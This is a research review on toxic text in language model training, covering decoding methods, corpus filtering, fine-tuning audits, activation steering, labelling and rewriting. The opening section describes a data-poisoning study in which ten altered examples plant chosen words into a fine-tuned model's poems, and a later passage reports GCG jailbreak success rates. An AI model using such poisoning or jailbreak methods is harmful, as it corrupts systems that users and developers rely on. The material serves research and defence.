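*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of data poisoning, provides a larger comparison of greedy decoding with sampling. It simulated an attacker who adds 10 altered examples to a set of 1,000 ordinary requests and answers. The altered answers all belonged to one task, such as writing a poem for a given title, and each contained a planted year, animal, place or person's name. After fine-tuning, the researchers counted how many of the model's poems contained a planted word.

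The test of decoding's effect used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 16 versions of the planted data. Sampling used a temperature of 0.7, $k = 64$ and $p = 0.95$.

| Planted in each altered example | Sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed word, once | 22.7% | 22.0% |
| One fixed word, five times | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Any word from a category, once | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| Any word from a category, five times | 51.0% | 50.3% |
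| Average | 38.9% | 38.4% |

For the same model and version of the data, the two decoding methods differed by 1.8 points on average. With 500 prompts each, chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

For some of the planted words, the gap between decoding methods after fine-tuning is probably close to the interaction, because the rate before fine-tuning should be near zero under either method. For example, a model seldom mentions Guatemala in a poem unless it has been trained to. This is less certain for animals, because birds are common in poems. Sun and colleagues report a rate of 0% before fine-tuning, but they measured it on unrelated tasks, not on the poems.

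Greedy decoding can also produce a planted word more easily than toxic text. The poems were supposed to be about 500 words long, and a single mention anywhere counted. There were therefore hundreds of positions where the word could become the most probable choice, while toxicity tests often stop after 20 tokens. The altered examples also trained the models in one consistent pattern for a single task, whereas the effect of a toxic corpus is spread over many words and contexts.

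The results for whole categories partly address the last point. When the altered examples contained seven different years, the models went on to use 39 different years on average. Spreading the trained behaviour over so many words could have kept any one of them from ranking first, but greedy decoding still produced category words almost as often as sampling did. The sampling used a temperature of 0.7, which already favours the most probable tokens, so plain sampling might have differed more from greedy decoding. Beam search was not tested.

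### Changing the settings or changing the weights

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, measured how far the toxicity scores of several altered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were from those of the original. They had each model respond to RealToxicityPrompts and scored the responses with Perspective. Their distance is the largest average difference that a small neural network can find between two sets of scores.

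Changing only the sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038. A version fine-tuned to refuse less had a distance of 0.076, twenty times as large. Another version, fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was even further away and more toxic.

Fine-tuning therefore changed toxicity far more than the sampling settings did. But Richter and colleagues changed the settings only for the original model, so we can't conclude that the interaction between fine-tuning and settings is small. The same change in settings might matter more in a model whose training has made toxic words fairly probable but not the most probable.

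### What is missing

The main toxicity experiments on small models each cover only some of the required combinations:

| Study | Toxic training text | Harmless training text | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nucleus sampling |
| Ryan Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Greedy |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | Plain sampling |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Mixed with harmless text | No | Nucleus sampling, beam search |
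| Hawkins and colleagues | No | Yes | Greedy |

Training on toxic text raised toxicity under nucleus sampling in GPT-2 and under greedy decoding in OLMo 1B. The difference between these results doesn't show whether the decoding method changes the effect, because the models, corpora and measures also differ. Someone may have compared both methods in the same setup and posted the results without a paper, but no such experiment is well known.

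### An experiment that would measure it

A suitable experiment could use three base models: GPT-2 Small for comparison with earlier work, OLMo 1B because its training data are public, and Llama-3.1-8B because it is larger and widely used. Researchers would fine-tune each model on two sets of comments from the Civil Comments dataset. One set would contain comments that more than 80% of annotators had called toxic, as in the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues. The other would contain comments that no annotator had called toxic. Both sets would have the same number of tokens, comments of similar length and, where possible, comments on the same news articles. Selecting comments by human labels would avoid circular evaluation.

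Each model needs several training runs on each set. With five different samples of comments per set, three models require 30 runs. The researchers should also save copies of each model after 10% and 30% of the training, since the outputs of greedy decoding and beam search can change abruptly at different points.

All other training choices should be the same for both sets. Sun and colleagues found planted words in 43.1% of outputs when they used LoRA on part of each model and in 4.7% when they trained all the weights. If the training method differed in this way between the toxic and clean copies, it would hide any effect of decoding.

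Every copy would then continue the same 5,000 non-toxic and 5,000 toxic prompts by up to 50 tokens each, with each of four methods: greedy decoding, plain sampling, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$, and beam search with a width of 10. Repetition penalties should be off. Beam search matters least of the four in practice, but the theoretical reasons to expect a difference are strongest for it.

The main measure would be toxic fraction, with mean toxicity as a secondary measure. With these measures, the two sampling methods could produce five continuations per prompt and the other two methods one without distorting the comparison. Results for toxic and non-toxic prompts should be reported separately, because opposite interactions between decoding method and fine-tuning could cancel out if the results were combined.

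Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that in related studies of how narrow fine-tuning causes broader misbehaviour, the measured rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misbehaviour. To avoid these problems in this experiment, the researchers should fix the prompts, classifier and threshold in advance, score every continuation with a second classifier as well, and measure each copy's perplexity on ordinary text.

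Many greedy continuations could be repetitive loops, even at 50 tokens. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, GPT-2's diversity score after ordinary fine-tuning was 1 out of 100 with greedy decoding, 17 with beam search and 92 with nucleus sampling, compared with 89 for human text. Those continuations were 256 tokens long, and shorter ones should repeat less. The researchers should report how long the continuations are, how many are distinct and how many end in a loop.

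Looping continuations should not be discarded, because fine-tuning may change which prompts lead to loops, and the remaining texts from the toxic and clean copies would then no longer answer the same prompts. Scoring only the first 20 tokens, before most loops set in, is a safer check. People should also rate a few hundred continuations from each combination of training text and decoding method.

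For each pair of training runs $s$, one toxic and one clean, the interaction between greedy decoding and plain sampling is

$$I_s = \big[T_s^{\text{toxic}}(\text{greedy}) - T_s^{\text{clean}}(\text{greedy})\big] - \big[T_s^{\text{toxic}}(\text{sampling}) - T_s^{\text{clean}}(\text{sampling})\big]$$

where $T$ is the toxic fraction. The original model's toxicity would cancel out of this formula, so the test does not depend on it, though the researchers should still measure it in order to report how far each copy moved.

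Five pairs of runs give five values of $I_s$ for each model, and a t-test can check whether their mean differs from zero. Treating the thousands of continuations as independent evidence would be wrong, because they all come from the same few training runs. If the five values had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.9 points either side of the mean, which is precise enough to detect an interaction of 3 points but not one of 1 point. The same calculation works for comparing nucleus sampling with plain sampling and beam search with plain sampling, with a correction for making three comparisons.

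The computing required would be modest by current standards. Each LoRA run took Sun and colleagues about half an hour on one data-centre GPU, although their training sets were small. Testing the 30 final copies would require generating 3.6 million short continuations.

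## What does removing toxic text from training data gain and cost?

Small models trained from scratch on filtered text produce fewer toxic continuations. In the largest experiment, a strict filter cut the toxic share of continuations about gender, race and religion from 3.9% to 1.2%. The filter also made the model worse at recognising toxic text and slightly worse at answering ordinary questions. In another experiment, filtering made a model worse at predicting text by and about minority groups. Researchers know less about filtering fine-tuning data. A fine-tuning set is usually small enough for people to read the doubtful examples, which avoids many of the errors of automatic filters.

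### How much toxic text do web corpora contain?

Gehman and colleagues classified 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText and about 4.3% of those in WebText as toxic. OpenAI excluded links from some offensive Reddit forums when it built WebText, but the dataset still contains at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted.

Estimates for other corpora vary widely. C4 is a large collection of English web pages from 2019, which Google cleaned to train its T5 models. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed every document above the same threshold, which was 24.2% of the corpus.

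Much of this gap probably exists because Google had already deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscenities and slurs, while the version Longpre and colleagues used still had those pages. The list alone would have removed 21.4% of the data. Even if all of that text were toxic, the two estimates would still differ by about two points. Length may explain some of the rest, because toxic documents were about 2.5 times as long as the average and so make up a larger share of the text than of the documents.

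In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used Detoxify to score individual sentences in the 2023 corpus of the BabyLM Challenge. The challenge is a yearly competition to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The corpus includes speech to children, children's books and film subtitles, yet toxic sentences were three times as common in it as in a mixture of Wikipedia and books like the one Google used to train its model BERT. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and judged the vast majority to be toxic.

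| Corpus | Unit | Share scored as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Documents | 2.1% |
| WebText | Documents | 4.3% |
| C4, after the word list | Documents | 0.6% |
| C4, before the word list | Share of data | 24.2% |
| The Pile (web pages, books, papers, code) | Share of data | 19.3% |
| BabyLM 2023 | Sentences | 3.1% |
| Wikipedia and books, as for BERT | Sentences | 0.95% |

A toxicity rate therefore means little without the unit, the classifier and any earlier filtering.

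### Filtering by web address, word list and classifier

The filter that needs the least computation drops every page from sites on a blocklist. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the training data of Llama 3 and the public corpus FineWeb as examples. Such lists mainly catch pornography, so they miss insults on ordinary sites. Blocking pornographic sites also removes harmless text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. The source of a text is only a rough guide to its content. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of -0.35 between news sites' reliability ratings and their share of toxic documents.

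Word lists filter the text itself, but they ignore context. Google's C4 filter removes a whole document if it contains one listed word, even if the document discusses why a slur is offensive. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all of which referred to dogs or other animals. Word lists also miss hateful text that contains no listed word.

Classifiers take some account of context, but they have a known bias against some groups and dialects, and they make more errors on text unlike their training data. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing classifier on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors in old documents further reduce accuracy.

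Arnett and colleagues responded by building Celadon, a classifier for historical text. They had Llama 3.1 rate 2 million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They then trained Celadon, a smaller model, on part of these ratings. Their pipeline keeps mildly toxic passages with a content warning and rewrites the worst ones, because digitised public-domain text is too scarce to throw away.

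The ratings are weakly validated, since the researchers compared Llama's ratings with human ones on only about 15 passages. Llama's ratings were also highly sensitive to any description of violence, which is a drawback for a corpus full of war reports.

### What stricter toxicity filters change

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on a different version of C4 or the Pile. Each model trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens, so filtering reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training. The toxicity filters removed documents that scored above a given threshold on Perspective, except for one "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

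To measure toxic generation, they drew 25 continuations per RealToxicityPrompts prompt by top-k sampling with $k = 40$ and recorded the toxicity probability. On prompts about gender, race and religion, they drew 50 and recorded the fraction that were toxic.

To measure how well each model recognizes toxic text, the researchers fine-tuned it on datasets of hateful, offensive or biased text and tested it on unseen examples. The table gives the average AUC over four tests, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the change in average score on a broad set of question-answering tests.

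| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic removed | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 90.1 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 88.9 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | 88.1 | -0.7% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | 87.5 | -1.2% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 87.3 | -2.0% |
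| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 84.3 | -2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% | 87.3 | not reported |

Each stricter threshold lowered toxic generation on all three sets of prompts. Recognition fell slowly as the threshold tightened to 0.5 and then dropped by three points. Most of that last drop came from the two hardest tests, which contain hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

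The small differences in toxicity recognition are uncertain, because Longpre and colleagues trained one model per filter and list two scores, 91.2 and 93.1, for the unfiltered C4 model on the same test. The evidence that filtering lowers recognition is stronger, because average recognition fell at every threshold on both C4 and the Pile.

A threshold of 0.3 removes 39% of the corpus, and the researchers point out that this loss of data could itself explain the fall in question-answering scores. They did not include a control that removed an equally large random part of C4, which would have tested this.

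On C4, filtering with a word list removed 21% of the data, while filtering with the Perspective classifier at a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% and reduced toxicity by roughly the same amount. On the Pile, the word list reduced toxic continuations of toxic prompts more than any Perspective threshold did, but it removed 29% of the data. These experiments also used Perspective to score the output, which may make the Perspective filters look better than they are.

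### Quality filters can raise toxicity

Developers often filter web text for quality as well. Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM models, which scores how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing between 9% and 54% of C4 as low-quality text improved the average question-answering score by 0.7 to 2.5%, even though the models were trained on less varied data. The strictest filter also raised the average score for recognizing toxic text from 88.8 to 90.3.

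Toxic generation also increased. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability rose from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%, depending on the threshold. On the identity prompts, the toxic share rose from 3.4% to between 3.8% and 4.3%, though the confidence intervals overlap. The increases were small, but they occurred at all four thresholds on every set of prompts.

One possible reason is that Perspective often rates well-written text as toxic. In the Pile, books had some of the highest quality scores and also the most profanity and sexual content. Removing the books from the Pile lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 45.4% to 43.5%, whereas removing Wikipedia raised it to 49.4%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages from C4 also raised toxicity. A developer who has filtered a corpus for quality still needs to check it for toxicity.

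### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 much more strictly, removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations from nucleus sampling, and the loss per token on unseen documents that scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

| Documents removed | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, toxic documents |
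|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity on both kinds of prompt, and it barely worsened the model's predictions of the least toxic documents. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 only about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third its size. The strictest filter also reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%.

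Even the mildest filter, which used a threshold of 0.2, removed far more harmless text than toxic text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, so for each of those, the filter also removed about 24 documents with lower scores.

The strictest filter raised perplexity on toxic documents from about 14 to 34. Part of this increase is intended, since a model that rarely writes abuse must give it a low probability. But the same change makes the model less useful for moderation and affects harmless text that resembles what the filter removed.

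To measure that effect, Welbl and colleagues compared losses before and after filtering on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people and on tweets in two dialects. Filtering raised the loss for every group and both dialects. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in a dialect closer to white speakers' usage. African American English was already rare in C4, appearing in an estimated 0.07% of documents.

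These gaps in loss can understate the harm. Suppose that a filter keeps every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. A model that had learned the filtered corpus perfectly would then give each text at least $\epsilon$ times its original probability, so the loss on a text of $n$ tokens could rise by no more than

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

per token. Welbl and colleagues prove this limit for filters that screen a model's output, and the same arithmetic applies to an ideal model trained on filtered data. If the filter discarded nine in ten texts about a group, the loss on 100-token texts about that group would rise by at most 0.023 per token. The model would nevertheless write about the group only about a tenth as often. A developer should therefore count how many documents about each group a filter removes, as well as measuring the loss.

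### A cleaner corpus for very small models

The BabyLM corpus is a recent example of training data that was changed because of toxic output. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the corpus and had it converse with a much larger model. When asked what it liked to do in summer, the small model replied with lines that resembled film dialogue, including "Look, I'm getting so angry."

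In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the call for papers for the 2026 challenge, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that models trained on the earlier corpus can produce toxic text and hate speech. They add that this output made it hard to keep a conversation going between the two models. The organisers have released detoxified corpora of 10 million and 100 million words, and a version that includes images.

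The analysis behind this decision includes the control that the larger experiments lack. Trhlik and colleagues classed 3.39% of the sentences in the 2023 corpus as toxic or hateful and trained the same small model on several versions of the corpus:

- With the toxic sentences deleted, the model showed significantly less stereotype bias and did slightly worse on tests of grammar and world knowledge.
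- With the same number of harmless sentences deleted, it did equally badly on those tests, but its bias fell by less.
- With the toxic sentences rewritten by Llama 3.3 70B, it did slightly better on the tests, but its bias fell only a little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting brought in Llama's own style and biases.

In this experiment, removing the toxic sentences helped, but the resulting loss of text did harm. This is limited evidence about toxic continuations, because the model fills in masked words and the researchers measured how often it preferred a stereotype to its opposite. They show the results only as curves.

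It is also unclear how much the new corpus helps, because Choshen and colleagues report no toxicity scores for models trained on the old and new versions. They write that they followed the procedure of Trhlik and colleagues, but don't specify whether they deleted the toxic sentences or rewrote them.

### Why fine-tuning data is a different case

The drawbacks measured so far all come from training models from scratch, when the corpus is a model's only source of vocabulary and general knowledge. A model has already learned most of this before fine-tuning, so deleting a few hundred toxic examples from a fine-tuning set should reduce its general ability only slightly, although no experiment described here has measured this directly.

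The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from Ryan Wang and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 1B. Leaving out the toxic Reddit sentences lowered toxicity without making the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit text. The experiment covered the last stage of pretraining, but like fine-tuning, it adapted a nearly finished model to a new kind of text.

Filtering also can't prevent all toxicity, especially in fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues found that even harmless data such as Dolly can make an instruction-tuned model more toxic, so developers also need to test the model's output.

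Fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller than pretraining sets, which makes it more practical for a person to check what a classifier flags. Suppose 1% of the examples are toxic and a classifier flags 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. In a set of 15,000 examples, about the size of Dolly, it would flag roughly 860, of which 120 would be toxic. At 20 seconds each, one person could read them all in under five hours. In the whole of C4, which has about 366 million documents, the classifier would flag about 21 million at the same rates, and one person reading at the same pace would need more than 50 working years.

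### How to audit a fine-tuning set

A developer can combine automatic scoring with human reading in five steps:

1. Score every example with two classifiers that learned from different data. Score long documents sentence by sentence as well, because one abusive sentence may hardly affect the score of a whole page. If the data consist of prompts and responses, score the responses separately, since training usually teaches the model to produce only those.
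2. Read the examples with high scores, those near the threshold and those on which the classifiers disagree. Also read a random sample of the examples that both classifiers passed. If 300 of these contain nothing toxic, the true rate among the passed examples is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.
3. Delete or rewrite the examples that readers judge to be toxic. Then compare the share removed from texts about different groups and in different dialects, and reread the deleted examples if one group has lost far more than the others.
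4. Fine-tune the model and compare its toxicity with that of the original. Use the same prompts and the same version of the classifier, and report the toxic fraction separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. At least some of the prompts should resemble what users will write.
5. Run the comparison with the decoding settings planned for deployment and with at least one other method.

Reading toxic text can be distressing. Welbl and colleagues let their annotators opt out or split their time between this work and other tasks, and surveyed their well-being. A language model can first screen the borderline examples, as Llama did for Arnett and colleagues, but people should check its judgments on more than 15 passages.

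If the audit removes many examples, two more training runs can show whether removing them made the model less toxic. One uses the original set, and the other uses that set with as many random harmless examples removed as the audit removed, as in the BabyLM experiment. If the model trained on the audited set is less toxic than both, removing toxic text is the likely reason. Several runs of each would make the comparison more reliable.

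If the product will use greedy decoding or a low temperature, plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is a good second test, because toxic words can become more probable without appearing in the output under the planned settings. Greedy decoding is a useful second test for a product that will use sampling. Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues tested their filtered models only with sampling, so their results do not show how much filtering helps under greedy decoding or beam search.

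If none of 3,000 independently sampled continuations is toxic, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%, but a service that produces a million outputs a day could still produce up to 1,000 toxic ones daily. A developer who releases the weights should test a wider range of settings, because other people will choose their own.

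## Can toxic text be kept in training without making the output toxic?

Toxic text can stay in the training data if a later step suppresses its effect on the output. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with 10% 4chan posts scored 46.08 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (on a scale from 0 to 100), compared with 31.15 for a model pretrained only on clean text. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, the model pretrained with 4chan posts was the less toxic of the two, scoring 13.02 compared with 29.67. Developers can also label toxic text, rewrite it, or use it to train a separate model whose predictions they subtract during decoding.

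### Pretraining with 4chan posts

For the main experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the researchers pretrained OLMo-1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data. Every version got the same amount of clean text from C4, so those with more toxic text trained for longer. The researchers trained each version twice with different random seeds.

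They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless statements and hateful ones targeting 13 groups of people. They scored the continuations with Perspective. The paper does not specify the decoding method or the number of continuations per prompt, so its scores are not comparable with those from other studies.

### Steering a model away from toxicity

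One of the later steps was activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that the model computes while it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed this version of it to make models more truthful. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. OLMo-1B has 384 of them. To reduce toxicity, the method works as follows:

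1. Feed the model texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe (a simple linear classifier) to tell the two kinds of text apart, and test it on other texts.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. The OLMo experiment used 30.
4. For each selected head, find the direction that leads from toxic to harmless, for example from the average output for toxic texts to the average for harmless ones.
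5. Shift the output of every selected head in that direction at each new token.

If $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, the shifted output is

$$a_h' = a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\theta_h$ is the direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The researchers used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). The shift happens before the model computes its token probabilities, so steering works with any decoding method, as Li and colleagues point out.

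The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The loss is on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Later step | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
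| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests when no later step was used, but less toxic with any of the six steps. Even a written instruction to be respectful nearly halved the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model's score hardly changed.

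Preference training, which followed supervised fine-tuning, made the largest difference. It halved the 4chan model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts but slightly raised the clean model's. The paper does not explain why the clean model did not improve.

### Why toxic data might help

The researchers argue that a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to represent toxicity separately from other concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If toxicity shares a direction with a harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from that concept.

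They measure the overlap for a concept $i$ with direction $v_i$ (a vector of length 1) as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A direction's overlap is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, the average overlap cannot be lower than 0.43. The researchers trained this model with varying amounts of data on some of the concepts. When these concepts were rare, they overlapped more than the others did, and their overlap fell towards the others' level of about 0.8 as the amount of data on them increased.

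Probes trained on 8,960 ToxiGen texts were more accurate on average in the OLMo-1B model trained on 25% 4chan posts than in the clean model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). That gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more attention heads with very accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads. These results fit the explanation that better separation made the model easier to steer, but they don't prove it.

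### Limits of the advantage

Strong steering damages the model, raising the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to 25. The same steering strength raises the two models' loss by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare them at equal loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model scored 14.28 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.85. The clean model with strong steering scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88, so the 4chan model's advantage had almost vanished. Its advantage remained large on ToxiGen, where it scored 8.19 and the clean model scored 19.82. But that test would favour steering if the researchers steered with the probes they had trained on ToxiGen texts.

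The best share of toxic text is uncertain too. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. The researchers chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it did best on ToxiGen, so the comparison may slightly overstate how well it performs. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

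All the models had about 1 billion parameters and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens. 4chan is an extreme source, and Google's word-list filter makes C4 unusually clean. A less strictly filtered web corpus may already contain enough toxic text for a model to represent toxicity well, in which case adding more might only do harm.

The advantage also depends on the later step staying in place. Anyone who has the weights can switch steering off, and further fine-tuning can undo preference training. Suppose that fine-tuning undoes a share $f$ of what supervised and preference training together achieved. The scores on RealToxicityPrompts would then be

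$$13.02 + 33.06f \quad \text{(10\% 4chan)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 29.67 + 1.48f \quad \text{(clean)}$$

The two are equal when $f$ is about 0.53. If fine-tuning undid more than that, the model pretrained on toxic text would again be more toxic. A loss that large is clearly possible, since harmless fine-tuning undid most of the effect of instruction tuning in two of the models Hawkins and colleagues tested, although those models and measures were different.

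The clean model and the 4chan model hardly differed in their resistance to deliberate attacks. The researchers ran GCG on 200 prompts. This automated attack searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance.

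### Labelling toxic text during pretraining

A developer can also tell the model which training text is toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split a corpus into 2,000-token samples, scored them for toxicity with Perspective, and added a label to the start of most of the clearly toxic and clearly harmless ones. The label was a number for some models, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and a sentence for others, such as "This is a non-toxic post." In the version with sentences, about two-thirds of the samples had no label. When the model is in use, the developer puts the harmless label in front of every prompt.

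The researchers compared this with filtering, in which harmless samples replaced the 4.14% that scored 0.5 or more. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt.

| Pretraining data | 1.3 billion parameters, plain prompt | 1.3 billion, harmless label | 8.3 billion, plain prompt | 8.3 billion, harmless label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 | – | 0.35 | – |
| Toxic samples replaced | 0.31 | – | 0.28 | – |
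| Labelled with a number | 0.34 | 0.16 | not tested | not tested |
| Labelled with a sentence | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Labelling reduced toxicity far more than filtering did when the harmless label came before the prompt, but less than filtering when the prompt had no label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that users can also use the toxic label to make the model write toxic text.

Labelling was not clearly better than filtering at preserving the ability to recognise toxicity. On tests of recognising offensive posts, the 8.3-billion-parameter model had an average AUC of 54.7 with the unchanged data, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with sentence labels. Replacing the toxic samples to keep the amount of text the same probably helped the filtered model.

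The benefit of labels also varies between tests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, sentence labels lowered the toxicity score from 41.40 to 18.99 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Labels can also guide the decoding method. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning token at random points in harmful training text, so the model learned to predict it wherever text was turning harmful. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, is a beam search that drops the partial sequences most likely to be followed by the warning token. Together with rewritten text and examples of refusals, SafeBeam reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%.

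Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add such material to the pretraining of 1.7-billion-parameter models. The best time depended on the decoding method. Under top-k sampling with $k = 10$, the safest base models saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and the added material after that. Under SafeBeam, adding the material from the start worked best.

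The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under top-k sampling. This resembles the 4chan result, but the other models were also trained on refusals, which directly teach a model to decline. The test measured how often models complied with harmful requests, not how toxic their wording was.

### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting keeps the subject of a toxic text and changes its wording. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite a collection of hate speech. They also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on the original texts. At each step of the rewriting, they lowered the logits of tokens that the fine-tuned model favored. When the two models' predictions differed strongly, they lowered the logits of more tokens and by larger amounts. They generated 18 versions of each text at six temperatures and kept the one that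 best combined a low Detoxify score with a meaning close to the original.

The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 640 rewritten texts and tested them on ToxiGen with nucleus sampling. For the kinds of hate that the rewritten texts covered, the toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.16 in Llama-2-7B. Much of the effect in GPT-2 came from using the toxic model during rewriting. In a separate test with simpler settings, fine-tuning on texts rewritten with a prompt alone lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability only to 0.48, and adding the toxic model to the rewriting lowered it to 0.26.

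These results do not show how much toxicity the rewriting prevents, because the main comparison includes no models fine-tuned on the original hate speech. It also includes no models fine-tuned on 640 unrelated harmless texts, which might have lowered toxicity too. The evaluation is partly circular because Detoxify was used both to select the rewritten texts and to score the final models.

The fine-tuned models' text was also less varied. In GPT-2, the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Its continuations also became shorter, which leaves less room for toxic words. The perplexity of Llama-2-7B's generated text rose from 7.46 to 18.42.

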